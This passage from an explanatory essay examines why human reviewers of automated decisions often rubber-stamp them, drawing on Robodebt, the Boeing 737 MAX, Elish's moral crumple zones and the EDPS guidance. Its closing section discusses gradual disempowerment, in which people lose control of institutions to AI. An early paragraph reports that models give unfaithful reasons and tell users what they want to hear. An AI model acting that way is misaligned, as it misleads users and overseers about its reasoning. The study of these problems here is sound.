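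A judge can also ask a clerk which cases they read, why they rejected an argument and what remains doubtful. A model will give reasons when asked, but Relins and Birks cite experiments in which such reasons often did not reflect what had determined the answer. People invent reasons after the fact too, but a judge can question a clerk about a case they claim to have read. Ascher recommends showing reviewers the prompts behind a draft, partly because models tend to tell users what they want to hear. A human subordinate may object instead, as Colleen Taylor did over Robodebt.

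When people do the drafting, the time it takes them also limits how much reaches the person who signs. A supervisor who needs one hour to review a memo that takes ten hours to write can keep up with ten writers. If AI lets each of them finish a memo in an hour, the supervisor receives ten hours of reading every hour. Code reviewers already face a version of this problem. Ascher would have reviewers' capacity determine how much AI-generated text an agency produces.

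The comparison with staff therefore holds as long as someone still does the analysis. If a clerk drafts with a model but reads every case and looks for missing ones, the judge can rely on the clerk as before. If the clerk only tidies the draft, nobody may know whether it is sound, and the judge has no better reason to trust it than the clerk did. The Transportation Department's plan would move its staff towards only tidying drafts. The department had already lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers who could have told officials what was wrong with a rule before they signed it.

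## Why would an organisation keep a reviewer who does not really review?

The invented benefits office keeps employing its clerk, even though a timer in the clerk's place would stop the same payments. A clerk who improves no decisions can still keep a legal rule from applying to the office, take the blame for a wrong suspension and reassure the public. One clerk is also cheap, whereas a proper review could cost more than the software saves.

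### What a token reviewer is worth

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, so an organisation that can point to a reviewer may escape the restrictions. In an explanation the ICO published, the British Home Office says its immigration tool, IPIC, "is not an automated decision-making tool" and only provides recommendations, which staff accept or reject.

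This argument holds if the staff really weigh the recommendations. The Home Office adds that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Its statement does not show that it uses reviewers to avoid the law. An appeal court in Amsterdam rejected Uber's similar argument about its drivers for lack of proof.

The savings are easier to calculate. The office would need 84 clerks to spend fourteen minutes, as it once did, on each of the 2,520 flags that one clerk now handles daily. Cigna's plan to add a nerve test to its bulk denials likewise saved money only because the doctor's review took almost no time.

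Officials also mention the human reviewer when the public is worried. The Home Office, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates and the company behind the Maven targeting system have all said that people remain responsible. Such assurances rarely come with a figure for how many decisions people changed. Elish (2019) observes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often talk about the "human in the loop" as if human judgement will always be there to supplement automation, although shared control is more complicated in practice. Green argues that oversight rules can make a flawed system seem legitimate. There is less evidence for this incentive than for the others, because what organisations say about their reviewers doesn't show whether the public believes it.

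### The moral crumple zone

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, which can then appear faultless.

At Three Mile Island, the operators made the accident worse by shutting off cooling pumps. But somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that clogged, but chose not to shut down the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed it mainly to human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor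 incident.

American coverage of Air France Flight 447 likewise focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed probes on that model and had begun replacing them, but had not yet reached this aircraft. Elish also objects to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if a crash follows the handover, only the pilot can have failed by that standard.

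Days after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the police chief in Tempe said Uber "would likely not be at fault". Prosecutors later charged the safety driver and not the company. Elish thought drivers could be blamed in a similar way with a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the car would change lanes by itself once the driver approved the change with the turn signal. Tesla was advertising the car's autonomy while insisting that the driver remained responsible.

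Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician rapidly typed an incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technician had no way to see the fault, and because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

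The welfare scandals seem to fit this explanation. They came to light over years, and the inquiries mostly blamed ministers, legislators and senior officials rather than the staff who handled the files. A moral crumple zone is therefore most likely after a sudden, public accident in which the operator could have noticed the problem.

Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She says that operators may end up taking the blame by accident or by intention, and her cases do not show that any company hired someone for that purpose. Blaming the operator doesn't always protect the company either, since US investigators criticised Uber as well as its driver. But a company that benefits from having someone to blame has less reason to redesign the job.

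### The reviewer's choice

The reviewer also has to go along with the arrangement. Suppose a reviewer thinks only about their own interests and has to decide whether to overrule a recommendation. Overruling is worthwhile if:

- (chance the advice is wrong) × (chance someone traces the error to the reviewer) × (penalty for approving an error) > (cost of overruling) + (chance the advice is right) × (penalty for a wrong override)

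Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the advice is wrong and a 0.1 chance that anyone would trace the error back. Approving an error carries a penalty of 100 if it is traced, a wrong override carries a penalty of 5, and the extra work of overruling counts as 2. The expected penalty for approving is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, and the expected burden of overruling is 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.5, so the reviewer approves. If the chance of tracing rises to 0.5, the expected penalty for approving becomes 15 and the reviewer overrules.

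| Change to the starting case | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of overruling | Reviewer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.5 | Approve |
| Chance of tracing rises to 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 | Overrule |
| Penalty for approving an error doubles | 6 | 5.5 | Overrule, just |
| Overruling takes no extra work | 3 | 3.5 | Approve |
| No penalty for a wrong override | 3 | 2 | Overrule |

In this example, abolishing the clerk's refusal form would not be enough to change the clerk's decision. The chance that a decision will be traced to the clerk matters most, and in a benefits office that chance is much higher for refusals than for approvals. A supervisor sees every refusal immediately, but a wrong approval comes to light only if the claimant complains and somebody looks up who approved it.

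More overruling isn't always better, though. A reviewer who overrules advice that is 30% likely to be wrong will be mistaken seven times in ten. That serves the public only if stopping a payment wrongly does more than 2.3 times as much harm as letting a fraudulent one continue. When the chance of tracing is 0.1, the reviewer overrules only advice that is at least 47% likely to be wrong. When the chance of tracing is 0.5, that threshold falls to about 13%, which could produce many needless overrides.

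The model also assumes that the reviewer already has an estimate of the error. Forming one takes effort, which a clerk who is going to approve anyway has no reason to make. Many people do more than the model predicts because they care about the result. Staff on the Allegheny child-welfare hotline overrode faulty scores even when they needed a supervisor's permission, and Colleen Taylor challenged Robodebt although she had little to gain.

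Real organisations also make disagreeing harder or riskier than agreeing. The Home Office requires reasons only for rejections, and Cigna's monthly scorecards gave its doctors a reason to clear cases quickly. The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that a subsidiary of another American insurer, UnitedHealth, wanted staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Families who sued UnitedHealth that month alleged that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth has said that the tool only guides care and does not decide coverage. If the allegation is true, a reviewer there could be punished even for a correct override, which would be a further deterrent beyond those in the model.

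### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

A regulator can also continue a review that has lost most of its effect. In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

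US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified outsiders, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Under a programme created in 2005, Boeing appointed about 1,500 of its own employees to act for the FAA, but still paid and supervised them. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

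The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. But an international panel of regulators found that the agency first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated them to Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for roughly 63 representatives. The engineers also had certification work to do.

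The representatives could have told the FAA what it was missing. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew this, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, after colleagues worried that calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later told the committee that its staff had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the same record shows they meant to use it only internally.

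In the model's terms, the programme had reduced the penalty for approving an error. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that, under the earlier one, representatives knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would. Some representatives also had strong reasons not to object. In Boeing's own survey of November 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived possible "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former managers of the 737 MAX programme knew of the survey but told the committee's staff that undue pressure was not a significant issue.

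Information also got lost inside the FAA. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to act more powerfully. The FAA's test pilots knew of the change, but the office that had delegated the work on MCAS learned of it only after the first crash.

The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report, so its harshest judgements, such as "regulatory capture", need support from elsewhere. An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general provides some. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. It also found that the programme did not ensure the representatives' independence.

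The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing later inappropriately influenced FAA tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests took place while the aircraft was awaiting approval to fly again.

A delegated review can still be genuine. Manufacturers' employees often know a design better than any official could, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 although manufacturers did much of their own certification. That safety record may also have helped to hide the weakness of the arrangement. The House committee thought the record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

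### Design or drift?

Much nominal review probably arises by accident, not because organisations want their reviewers to fail. Managers cut a budget, or a caseload grows, and nobody notices that the review no longer works. The overloaded code reviewers whom He and colleagues studied are one example. Staff losses at the US Transportation Department could also weaken its checks on AI-drafted rules without anyone planning it.

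The FAA's weak oversight of Boeing resulted from both staff shortages and deliberate choices. Nobody has shown that its officials wanted an ineffective check, but the 2005 programme deliberately reduced contact between FAA experts and Boeing's representatives, partly to cut the number of inquiries the experts had to answer. The inspector general had reported weaknesses in the programme by November 2011. In 2015, unions told government auditors that the FAA already had too few inspectors and engineers to watch its representatives. A month before the certification, three unions warned that a planned reorganisation assumed that a company under financial pressure would always judge its own work correctly. A timeline by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020) shows that Boeing, the FAA and the inspector general were all identifying problems during the certification. Managers who leave a check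 unchanged after such warnings are making a decision, even if nobody chose the original weakness.

Investigators who want to tell drift from design have to look at what managers knew and did.

| Evidence | Suggests drift | Suggests design |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from before the launch | They allowed time for a proper check, and the caseload later outgrew it | They counted on savings that left no time for one |
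| Rules for reviewers | Agreeing and disagreeing take similar effort | Only disagreement needs a reason, or targets reward agreement |
| Response to warnings | Managers add staff, slow the work or admit the problem | Managers dismiss the warning, conceal it or punish the person who gave it |
| Error checks | Nobody thought of rechecking approvals | Managers stopped rechecking after a bad result |
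| Public and legal claims | Managers believe the review works | Managers cite the review although their own records show that it does not |

By this test, Robodebt was closer to deliberate design, because its savings depended on keeping staff out and officials concealed a warning. Cigna also counted on a very cheap check, but the company may have believed that such simple denials needed no more. Internal estimates show what managers expected to save, but only sometimes show why they thought the saving was safe.

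No single feature of a review process proves that an organisation meant the review to be ineffective. A rule that requires reviewers to give reasons only when they reject the software's recommendation may be meant to discourage rejections, or its designer may have wanted better data on the software's errors. How managers act after someone points out that the rule discourages rejections is stronger evidence, because they can no longer claim not to have known.

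Most of this evidence is in internal documents, which outsiders usually see only after a disaster. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and a whistleblower, not Boeing, gave it the survey about undue pressure. Outsiders can see little more than an approval log from the benefits offices, insurers and ministries that nobody has investigated.

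## What makes review work again, and when should it be dropped?

An office whose reviewers approve nearly everything can change how they work or what it sends them. If neither helps, it has to decide whether to keep human review.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think at the moment of decision, for example by hiding the machine's advice until they have given their own answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong.

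In one design, participants chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. People using these designs followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they still accepted some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone.

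The designs that worked best were the ones participants liked and trusted least, so an office that adopts them should expect complaints from staff. These designs gave the most help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the people an office most needs to help.

Forcing has also failed in more serious tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Answering first did not protect the physicians who classified heart sounds either. It also takes about as long as doing the case without the machine, and it requires evidence to judge from, so the clerk in the invented benefits office, who has none, could only guess.

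Making answers easier to check may help more. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. In the benefits office, that would mean putting the claimant's letter next to the flag.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists an easier change, requiring a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. This would remove the clerk's incentive to approve just to avoid a form. But staff can paste in the same reason each time, as clinicians do when they dismiss allergy warnings by writing that they will "take precautions".

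### Planted errors and second reviewers

Planted errors make wrong cases less rare, which helped students find more targets in laboratory searches. They also give an office a set of cases whose right answers it already knows, which it rarely has otherwise. The office can then estimate how many errors a clerk catches without waiting for claimants to complain. If it adds 40 wrong flags to a clerk's queue over a month and the clerk stops ten, the clerk catches roughly a quarter of errors of that kind.

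One planted flag for every 50 real ones adds only 2% to the workload, but the software must cancel each planted suspension before it takes effect, or a claimant will lose money because of a test. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted cases by an accidental feature, such as an odd claim number, and then catch them while still missing real errors.

A second reviewer costs much more. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's independent data protection authority, describes two versions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a sequential check, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In a parallel check, each person decides without knowing the other's answer, so neither can follow the other. The AI Act's rule that two people must separately verify a remote biometric identification match resembles the parallel check.

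Even separate reviewers miss some of the same errors. Suppose the software makes 100 errors, and 25 of them leave no trace in the file. Each reviewer misses all of those and a fifth of the other 75, or 40 in total. Two reviewers together would still miss the 25 untraceable errors and three others, or 28 in total. Giving one reviewer access to the employer's records might catch more errors than hiring a second reviewer to read the same file. Adding a second check without adding staff also halves the time for each reading.

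*Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*, an EDPS slide deck for a Council of Europe audience, adds a string of question and exclamation marks to the clause that lets lawmakers exempt police and border authorities from the two-person rule.

### Giving reviewers less to review

Caseload caps protect the time that every other remedy needs. Research cited by Naito (2026) in *Flow-by-Flow* found that patent examiners whose promotions cut their hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less often valid.

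Naito's argument concerns places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices and scientific journals. Generative AI lets submissions grow by a percentage each year, whereas an office usually adds reviewers a few at a time. If capacity stays fixed:

- years until overload = ln(capacity ÷ present load) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth in load)

An office that uses half its capacity will reach its limit in 2.6 years if its load grows 30% a year. Each doubling of the staff adds another 2.6 years. If growth were halved to 15%, the original staff could handle the load for five years.

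Naito therefore proposes capping reviewers' hours, say at 100 a week for the whole office, and carrying unfinished cases over to the next week. Managers would set the cap below the workload at which errors start to rise. The cap keeps each review thorough, but the queue grows as long as more cases arrive than reviewers can finish. Applicants would then see the overload as a delay, whereas without the cap it would show up only as worse decisions.

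An office can slow incoming cases by limiting how many each verified person submits. Naito also suggests scoring each submission's likely burden, based on features a computer can count, such as pages and references. But people adapt to such measures. After the European Patent Office started charging for extra claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent protects), applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

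In Naito's simulation, the whole scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. If applicants learned to defeat the score within about six years, most runs showed no gain. The limit on submissions held up best. Naito assumed the growth rates rather than measuring them, so the simulation is better evidence for which measures last than for how long they last.

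Limits also keep people out. Naito gives an example of a requirement that AI cannot meet: a verified person must wait in an office, for up to sixteen hours if the submission is very heavy. Naito does not recommend this as it stands, because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away.

The benefits office has an easier problem, because its own software produces the flags. It could raise the threshold until each clerk receives 30 flags a day, which would leave fourteen minutes for each. With one clerk, the other 2,490 payments now flagged each day would continue, including some fraudulent ones. The office would have to decide whether paying those does more harm than the wrong suspensions it now imposes, a question it can avoid while the clerk signs everything.

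Reviewing one rule can also replace reviewing many single cases. A caseworker who notices that the software counts compensation as hidden savings can help everyone in the same position as the claimant with the compensation payment, while clearing that claimant helps only her. Claude Code's users likewise rejected far more plans than individual commands. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw, and standing permissions did worse than case-by-case approval in Yan's experiment. An office that reviews rules still has to test them on old cases and check some of the results.

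### How many approvals to audit

An auditor who wants to know whether a clerk is letting errors through can recheck a random sample of approvals. If 5% of them are wrong, each one the auditor draws has a 95% chance of being right:

- chance that a sample of n approvals contains no error = 0.95ⁿ

If 5% of a clerk's approvals are wrong, an auditor who checks 59 of them at random has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The auditor needs to check about the same number whether the clerk approved 2,500 cases or 250,000.

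| Share of approvals that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at fourteen minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 14 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 70 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 699 hours |

These sample sizes assume that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 60% of errors, they need to check 99 approvals to detect a 5% error rate.

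An office with a 1% error rate would have at least one error in a sample of 59 approvals about 45% of the time, so finding one doesn't prove that the rate is 5%. To distinguish a 5% rate from a 1% rate, the auditor could draw 132 approvals and flag the office if four or more are errors. That would catch about 90% of offices with a 5% error rate and wrongly flag about 4% of those with a 1% rate.

The EDPS notes that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect and does not help people whose cases are not in the sample. If 5% of 2,520 approvals are wrong, 126 people have lost a payment by mistake, and a sample of 59 will include about three of them. The audit protects the others only if the office rechecks the remaining approvals or stops the software. The EDPS also wants samples to represent different groups and to include more high-risk cases. If a minority makes up a tenth of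 claimants, a simple random sample of 59 would include about six of them, too few to reveal whether the software treats them worse.

### What the EDPS recommends

The EDPS warns that adding a person "does not inherently ensure better outcomes" and should not be used to deflect accountability. When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to protect people accordingly.

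The EDPS says reviewers need secure jobs and training that includes examples of the system failing, in addition to the time, competence and authority that any real review requires. Organisations should also give them a clear interface and understandable reasons for each output. After a failure, organisations should look for causes in the design of the job before blaming the reviewer. The EDPS also recommends outside audits of how staff use the system, and easy ways for affected people to complain and appeal.

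The EDPS recommends explanations but acknowledges that they can make people trust a wrong answer. It also describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. More time or a better screen would not correct that. The EDPS does not rank its measures or say how much each one improves decisions, and it calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight works.

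### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green thinks governments should stop treating human review as their main safeguard. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 require that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

One flaw Green finds in policies requiring human oversight is that little evidence supports them. An organisation can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token person. Officials with discretion follow bad automated advice and often override good advice. Policies that ask for meaningful input tend to require that the person can override the system, understands it and considers all the relevant information. But according to Green, most overrides make decisions worse, explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and automation bias persists after training.

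The other flaw is that the promise of review makes bad systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because if the score never changes a sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries about errors and fairness remain.

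The promise of review also shifts blame to lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigators. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use the system. Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust system just, since a system that violates people's rights may do more harm when it is accurate.

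Green proposes institutional oversight instead, which puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency must first write a public justification. It must show that the use does not cross a "red line", as Green thinks police facial recognition does, and then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted.

| | The decision needs little individual judgement | The decision needs a lot of it |
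|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Under Green's proposal, if the plan combines people and an algorithm, the agency has to test the combination, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who would use it. The agency should assume that oversight will fail unless the tests show otherwise. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan, and the agency should keep monitoring after the launch. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Federal agencies could publish their plans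 for comment, as they do with new regulations.

### Replies to Green

Some evidence is more favourable to people working with algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. But those studies don't isolate what human judgement contributed, and courts that adopted risk scores may also have changed other practices. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's staff caught many errors, but most research in this area still supports Green's pessimism.

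A better objection is that the table sends every untested combination back to people alone without requiring proof that people alone decide well. In the bail court where 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, waiting for better evidence would also have done harm. Green replies that agencies that reject an algorithm can still reform the old process in other ways. They could also apply Green's test to both the existing process and the proposed one, and compare them on the same cases.

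Public approval may also become a formality. A council that receives a long technical report an hour before the vote is in much the same position as the clerk. Elected politicians can cause the fault themselves, as the Dutch parliament did when it passed a benefits law without a hardship clause. The EDPS, which favours public evaluation before deployment, describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that partly addresses this. Laux would build distrust into the institution by rotating overseers, having several people decide together, publishing test results and letting courts review the arrangement.

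These replies weaken Green's proposal as a guarantee but not its best feature, which is that an agency required to test its reviewers before launch can discover that ten seconds is too short while it can still change the plan. Australia's government failed to do this with Robodebt.

### Dropping the step openly

Sometimes the tests show that a reviewer adds nothing and that no affordable change would help. If the algorithm is good and the decision needs little individual judgement, the office can then remove the reviewer and tell people that software makes the decision. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced most approval prompts with an automatic check.

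Dropping token review can help the people affected. A token reviewer may obscure the rights that European law gives them against automated decisions, and without one, the manager who chose the software can no longer blame the clerk. The clerk could instead spend those seven hours a day examining 30 disputed cases for fourteen minutes each. Where the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, removing the reviewer can also reduce errors, as it would have in the experiment on fake hotel reviews.

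Before dropping review, the office should compare decisions made with and without the reviewer. A clerk who misses 90% of wrong flags may still stop ten wrong suspensions in every 10,000 flags. At 2,520 flags a day, that is two or three people. If the software is also wrong too often to run alone, removing the clerk would end the pretense of oversight without fixing the errors. In that case, Green recommends that the office improve the algorithm or stop using it.

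### What a weak reviewer still provides

The best argument for keeping a person is that claimants need someone to appeal to. Green objects that appeals burden people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. An appeal therefore can't replace a sound first decision, but a claimant who does appeal needs an official who can read her letter and restore the payment. Keeping the clerk who approved the suspension in ten seconds doesn't meet that need.

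People also object to having a machine judge them. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions dehumanising, and less fair and trustworthy than human ones. This is a reason for someone to listen to the claimant. A stranger who clicks approve without reading the file does not address the objection, and the claimant may also feel deceived if she later learns how the office really decided.

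The clerk isn't needed for accountability either. Somebody should have to explain and correct a wrong suspension, and the manager who set the threshold can do that better than the clerk. An office that removed the clerk without naming that manager as responsible would leave the claimant with nobody to hold to account, which is worse than having a weak reviewer.

A weak reviewer may be most useful for stopping the whole system. A clerk who can't judge a flag in ten seconds can still notice that the software has flagged 2,000 people in an hour when it normally flags 360. To act on this, the clerk needs a button that halts every suspension, permission to press it without first proving a fault, and occasional drills in which the office simulates a surge and times the response.

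## Can society lose control while people still sign every decision?

A court, a journalist or a new minister can still correct one benefits office whose clerk approves everything the software proposes. That becomes harder if courts, newspapers and ministries also approve whatever their own software proposes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, without any system seizing power. They also published the argument as *Position* (2025), a conference paper that defends a view instead of reporting an experiment, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

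### Why institutions have served people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, two things keep institutions roughly in line with what people want. People control them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and judgement, so they have to keep enough people willing to cooperate. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers must take some account of them, even if it holds no elections.

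The invented benefits office would need 84 clerks to check its flags properly, and it would then depend on people in this way. Any of the clerks could read a claimant's letter, object to a rule, resign or call a newspaper. The office now needs only one clerk. The minister still answers to parliament and a person still signs every decision, but the office does not need many people to agree that its actions are reasonable.

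In an online exchange with a critic, *Also very rough response*, Kulveit draws a comparison with the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name. Centuries ago the king had a large say in customs duties and could use the revenue, but now he has almost none of that power. Kulveit expects AI systems working for a government to serve the institution itself, while officials "will just rubber-stamp" its decisions.

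### From one office to a whole society

Applied to human oversight, the argument has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence from the sectors studied | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Each office gains by checking less | Good: Cigna's denials and the Robodebt budget | Whether the gain lasts once errors come to light |
| Rivals that check more fall behind | Very little | Whether competition punishes careful organisations in general |
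| The remaining signatures hide the change | Good for single offices: approval logs, court orders, the Deloitte report | Whether a whole country could fail to notice |
| The power to take decisions back weakens through lack of use | Some, for individual skills | Whether institutions and voters lose it too |

Organisations often save money by keeping a reviewer who does not really review. The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work by itself. But the savings may not last, as the Robodebt repayments show.

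Whether careful organisations fall behind depends on who pays for mistakes. Checking pays for the organisation only if:

- share of decisions that are wrong × share of those the reviewer catches × cost of an error to the organisation > cost of one check

Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, its software gets 2% of them wrong, and reviewers who cost $2 a claim catch half the errors. Each error costs the patient $300 and the insurer $50. The review costs the insurer $200,000 and saves it $50,000, but it saves patients $300,000. A rival that drops the review has $150,000 more to spend on lower premiums. If regulators made each error cost the insurer $250, dropping the review would lose money.

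Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict oversight to lose out to firms that automate more decisions. This holds if an error costs the insurer $50, but not if it costs $250. The cases in insurance, medicine and software do not show which situation is more common, because nobody compared how careful and careless firms fared. Benefits offices have no direct rivals, and airlines must all meet the same training rules, so no airline can save money by dropping simulator tests.

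*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests how the pressure might begin. Before people compete with AI working alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, while the people in them let the AI shape their judgements, important work could drift away from human values. The study's evidence for this is limited. It examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found a severe potential for such loss of judgement in fewer than one in a thousand. Most of those conversations took place outside the institutions the argument concerns.

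The evidence that signatures can hide a loss of control is stronger, and comes from the approval logs of individual offices. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting loss of control from public information, therefore recommends monitoring the quality of oversight as well as its existence.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose that governments and organisations track the human share of "decisive coalitions", because no single change will look catastrophic. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. A simple headcount would miss nominal review, since it would include a clerk who only signs off on automated decisions. The measure would have to count only people whose refusal would change the result and who know enough to refuse.

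In the last step, people may lose the ability to go back to working without AI. Airline pilots lost some of their mental skills to automation, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a similar loss among people who review AI's work. *I started with a workplace question*, a post about a survey of employees, reports that daily AI users showed the strongest signs of dependence, including difficulty doing tasks on their own. The employees were describing themselves, though, and people who already find a task hard may use AI more.

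In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an institution can keep its legal authority over a system after reversing that system has become impractical. If parliament ordered a benefits office to decide every case by hand, an office with one clerk, no experienced caseworkers and no working arrangement for obtaining payroll records could not comply for months or years. None of the cases in the sectors studied includes a measurement of such a loss of capacity across a whole institution. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that delegation alone does not prove disempowerment, because people may still be able to revise or replace the arrangement.

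### Can an unused veto still keep a system in line?

People need not use a power often for it to work. An organisation that fears a veto will avoid provoking one, so a reviewer who never overrules the software may still influence what its designers let it recommend. The threat works if:

- chance of a veto × cost of the veto to the organisation > gain from ignoring people's wishes

If an organisation would gain 10 by ignoring people's wishes but lose 1,000 from a veto, any chance of a veto above 1% is enough to deter it. The veto might then go unused for decades because the threat of it works. A low override rate, or a long period without a strike or a revolt, is therefore weak evidence that people have lost control.

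But the threat of a veto must stay believable, and reliance on machines can reduce both the chance of a veto and its cost to the organisation. A clerk who sees only a score hardly ever knows when to object, so the chance of a veto is close to zero. A strike today stops production, but a refusal would cost the organisation less if machines did most of the work. If that cost fell from 1,000 to 50, the chance of a veto would have to exceed 20% for the threat to work.

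Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about revolt, a check on governments that people seldom use. Rulers have to take it seriously partly because they need human soldiers and police, who may refuse to act against a crowd. If machines replaced them, the threat would weaken. This is conjecture, since no government has yet replaced its security forces with machines. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat conflict too briefly and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain a revolution.

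No British monarch has refused royal assent to a bill since 1708, although the law still requires it, and a refusal now would probably cause a constitutional crisis. But participants in the exchange with Kulveit disputed whether kings lost their power quietly. One pointed out that opponents executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and that later kings gave way with those examples in mind. Another observed that medieval kings, though supreme on paper, already depended on the support of nobles. This history supports the claim that a formal power can remain after the real power is gone, but it is poor evidence that real power disappears unnoticed.

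A reserve power can thus be real if its holders can notice a problem, refuse, and manage without the system afterwards. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires them to maintain expertise and institutional knowledge. The benefits office could test this by deciding one day's flags by hand each year and checking how many it finished and how many it got right.

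### Institutions have recovered before

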